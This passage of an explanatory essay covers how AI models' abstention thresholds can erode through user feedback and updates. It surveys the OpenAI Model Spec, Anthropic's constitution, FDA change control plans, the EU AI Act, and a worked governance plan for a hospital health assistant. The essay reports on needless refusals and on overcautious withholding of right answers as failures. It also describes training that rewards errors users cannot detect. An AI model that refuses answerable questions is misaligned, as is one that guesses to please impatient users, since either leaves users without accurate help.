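The best argument for letting user feedback set the threshold is that it combines millions of reactions from people who know their own needs, and can adapt to each subject without a committee. This might work well for code that users run straight away. But when users can't check the answers, feedback rewards the errors they miss, and nobody is responsible for the resulting threshold.

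Feedback can still be useful when the developer sets the target, as in Lee and colleagues' method and Cursor's autocomplete.

Even a setting that engineers can read may change by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. The same update unintentionally shortened a third setting, Extended, which people use when they want more careful reasoning. OpenAI restored it on 4 February. An accidental change to an abstention threshold in a model's weights would probably be harder to find, because there is no setting to check.

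Monitoring can make the response much quicker. In June 2025, OpenAI released an o4-mini update meant to improve the length of replies, then withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. A similar alarm for abstention would need the probe questions described earlier, since unnoticed errors don't produce flags.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

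The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has a section called "Express uncertainty". In it, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

Hedging a wrong guess doesn't make it better than giving no answer, but ranking these outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another still allows almost any threshold. OpenAI asks models to be more cautious when an error could cause serious harm, and tells them not to state their uncertainty as a percentage unless someone asks.

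The examples in the Spec show that OpenAI also sees some abstentions as failures. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. Replying "I can't answer that" or guessing that the pill is ibuprofen breaks the rules. On a hard maths problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while admitting failure after several real attempts is only a minor fault.

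In that version, "Express uncertainty" was a Guideline, the weakest of the five levels. OpenAI has since published three more versions. The latest, published on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz notes that Guidelines are still weak defaults, which a model can set aside if the context suggests that the user would want it to. A model could learn to treat a user's impatience as a sign that the user wants it to set the Guideline aside and guess.

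The Spec covers OpenAI's GPT models in ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI trains those models to follow it but acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Like a rule in a prompt, the document can't show whether training has lowered the threshold. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests for how well its models follow the Spec. Such tests could detect a falling threshold if they included enough borderline questions and OpenAI used them to compare every version.

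Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its general-access Claude models, though it doesn't fully apply to some specialised models. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution's honesty standards include being calibrated. This would rule out erosion in which the model becomes overconfident, but not erosion in which it becomes willing to answer with less confidence. A model that says "I'm about 30% sure it's 3 July" can be perfectly calibrated and still have a very low threshold.

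Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A system card could reveal erosion of the threshold if it gave abstention rates and selective risk for the old and new models on the same questions.

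### The FDA's change control plans

The update procedure that Feng and colleagues tested in simulations in 2019 has become official US policy for medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan a company should submit if it wants to keep updating an AI-enabled device without a new application each time. The plan should cover the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and release them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

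The guidance applies to AI-enabled devices in all three of the FDA's main review routes: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on the market, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices. It doesn't cover a general chatbot that its developer doesn't intend for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The guidance also isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

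Whether a plan would catch an eroding threshold depends on what the company promises to measure. Suppose a device that declines unclear scans reads 800 of 1,000 with 95% accuracy, making 40 errors. After retraining, it reads 900 with 93% accuracy, making 63 errors. If the plan allows accuracy on the scans the device reads to fall by up to 3 percentage points, the update passes even though errors have risen by more than half. A plan that also limited changes in the share of scans the device reads, or set a penalty for each wrong reading, would stop the update.

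A plan could also say whether the company may train on users' reactions. If doctors click "accept" on the device's readings and the company wants to train on those clicks, the FDA could ask how many accepted readings were wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in many products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, but they aren't required to set an abstention threshold.

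Three of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could apply to erosion of the threshold. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and it explicitly mentions feedback loops. The third rule requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

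A drop in the threshold could count as a substantial modification even if nobody edited a setting, because the definition depends on the effect of a change. But planned changes don't count as substantial if the provider described the learning process and its effects on performance in the original assessment. And if each update lowers the threshold by half a point, a provider may conclude each time that the system still complies. Article 72 would help most if the provider's monitoring plan compared each version with the one that passed the assessment.

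These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Even on the original timetable, a maker of medical AI would not yet have to meet them in December 2026.

### Dividing control of a medical information assistant

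Several parties can share control of the threshold if each has a limited role. Suppose a hospital uses an outside developer's model to run an assistant that answers patients' health questions. An assistant that only explains general medical information may not legally count as a medical device, so the hospital might have to set the limits on each party's role itself.

1. A clinical governance committee of doctors and pharmacists sets the floor for plain answers. It judges a wrong answer to be 4 times as bad as a right one is good for general questions, and 19 times as bad for drug doses. The floors are therefore 80% and 95%.
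2. The department that runs the assistant can be stricter. It chooses 85% for general questions, because its staff have time to answer the ones the assistant declines.
3. When the assistant declines a general question, the patient can ask to see its best guess, labelled as a guess, if its confidence is at least 60%. This option isn't available for doses.
4. The growth team, whose job is to increase use of the assistant, can propose changes and test designs. It has no authority to lower the floor.
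5. Every change to the settings, prompt or model needs an approval in a log, with the name of the person who asked for it, the name of the person who approved it, the reason, and the probe-set results before and after.

The floor has to apply to the assistant's measured behaviour as well as to the number in the code. Suppose the developer updates the model and the cut-off remains at 0.85, but only 76% of answers with scores near the cut-off are now right. The assistant has fallen below the committee's floor, and the hospital should keep the old version until it has recalibrated the scores. A sample of 400 graded answers near the cut-off has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is only just large enough to show such a drop.

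The same rule covers indirect changes. If the growth team asks for shorter replies, and the new prompt cuts abstention on general questions in the probe set from 30% to 22%, the log would record that drop even though the team hadn't mentioned abstention. Adding a "try again" button would require the same probe-set test.

The table shows what might happen to 10,000 general questions in a month if the assistant is calibrated.

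| Confidence | Questions | Best answer right | Best answer wrong | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,000 | 6,650 | 350 | A plain answer |
| 82% | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | "I don't know", with the option of a guess |
| 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | "I don't know", with the option of a guess |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | "I don't know" |

If no one asks for a guess, the assistant withholds 1,920 right answers to avoid 1,080 wrong ones. At the committee's penalty of 4, this gains 2,400 points overall. But the department's stricter setting gives up the 100 points the assistant would have gained by answering the 1,000 questions at 82% confidence, so the extra caution is justified only if the staff's answers are worth more than that.

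The labelled guesses might recover some of the lost value. Suppose patients ask for a guess on a quarter of the 2,000 questions that offer one, and see 380 right guesses and 120 wrong ones. If they trust all of them, the option loses 100 points. If they check a guess before acting on it, a wrong one does no harm and a right one is worth perhaps half a point, because checking takes time. The option therefore gains points overall if patients check more than about a third of the guesses. Zhou and colleagues' participants usually chose to check answers that came with such a warning, but a patient who has just asked for a guess may be more inclined to believe it.

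The hospital should also keep these requests out of the training data. Each one could look like evidence that a patient preferred an answer over "I don't know", and training on them could slowly lower the threshold the committee is supposed to control.

Xing's argument also applies to safety, because some patients will go elsewhere for answers. If they take 1,200 of the 3,000 declined questions to a general chatbot that answers everything with the same accuracy, they will get about 430 wrong answers, probably without labels. The committee could reduce this risk by ensuring that every "I don't know" includes a phone number or a link to a reliable page.

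The arrangement also takes time, because clinicians have to grade answers and attend meetings, and an improved model has to wait for approval. The committee may also become too cautious because, like any outside body, it will seldom hear about right answers that the assistant withheld. It should therefore see a graded sample of withheld answers every month.

In urgent cases, the floor can do harm. Suppose someone asks whether to go to hospital after taking too many tablets. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a bare "I don't know" loses 2 because it causes delay, the best threshold is 40%. If the assistant instead connects the person to a poison helpline, and that earns 0.5 points, the best threshold is 90%. Before choosing a floor, the committee therefore has to decide what the assistant does after it abstains.
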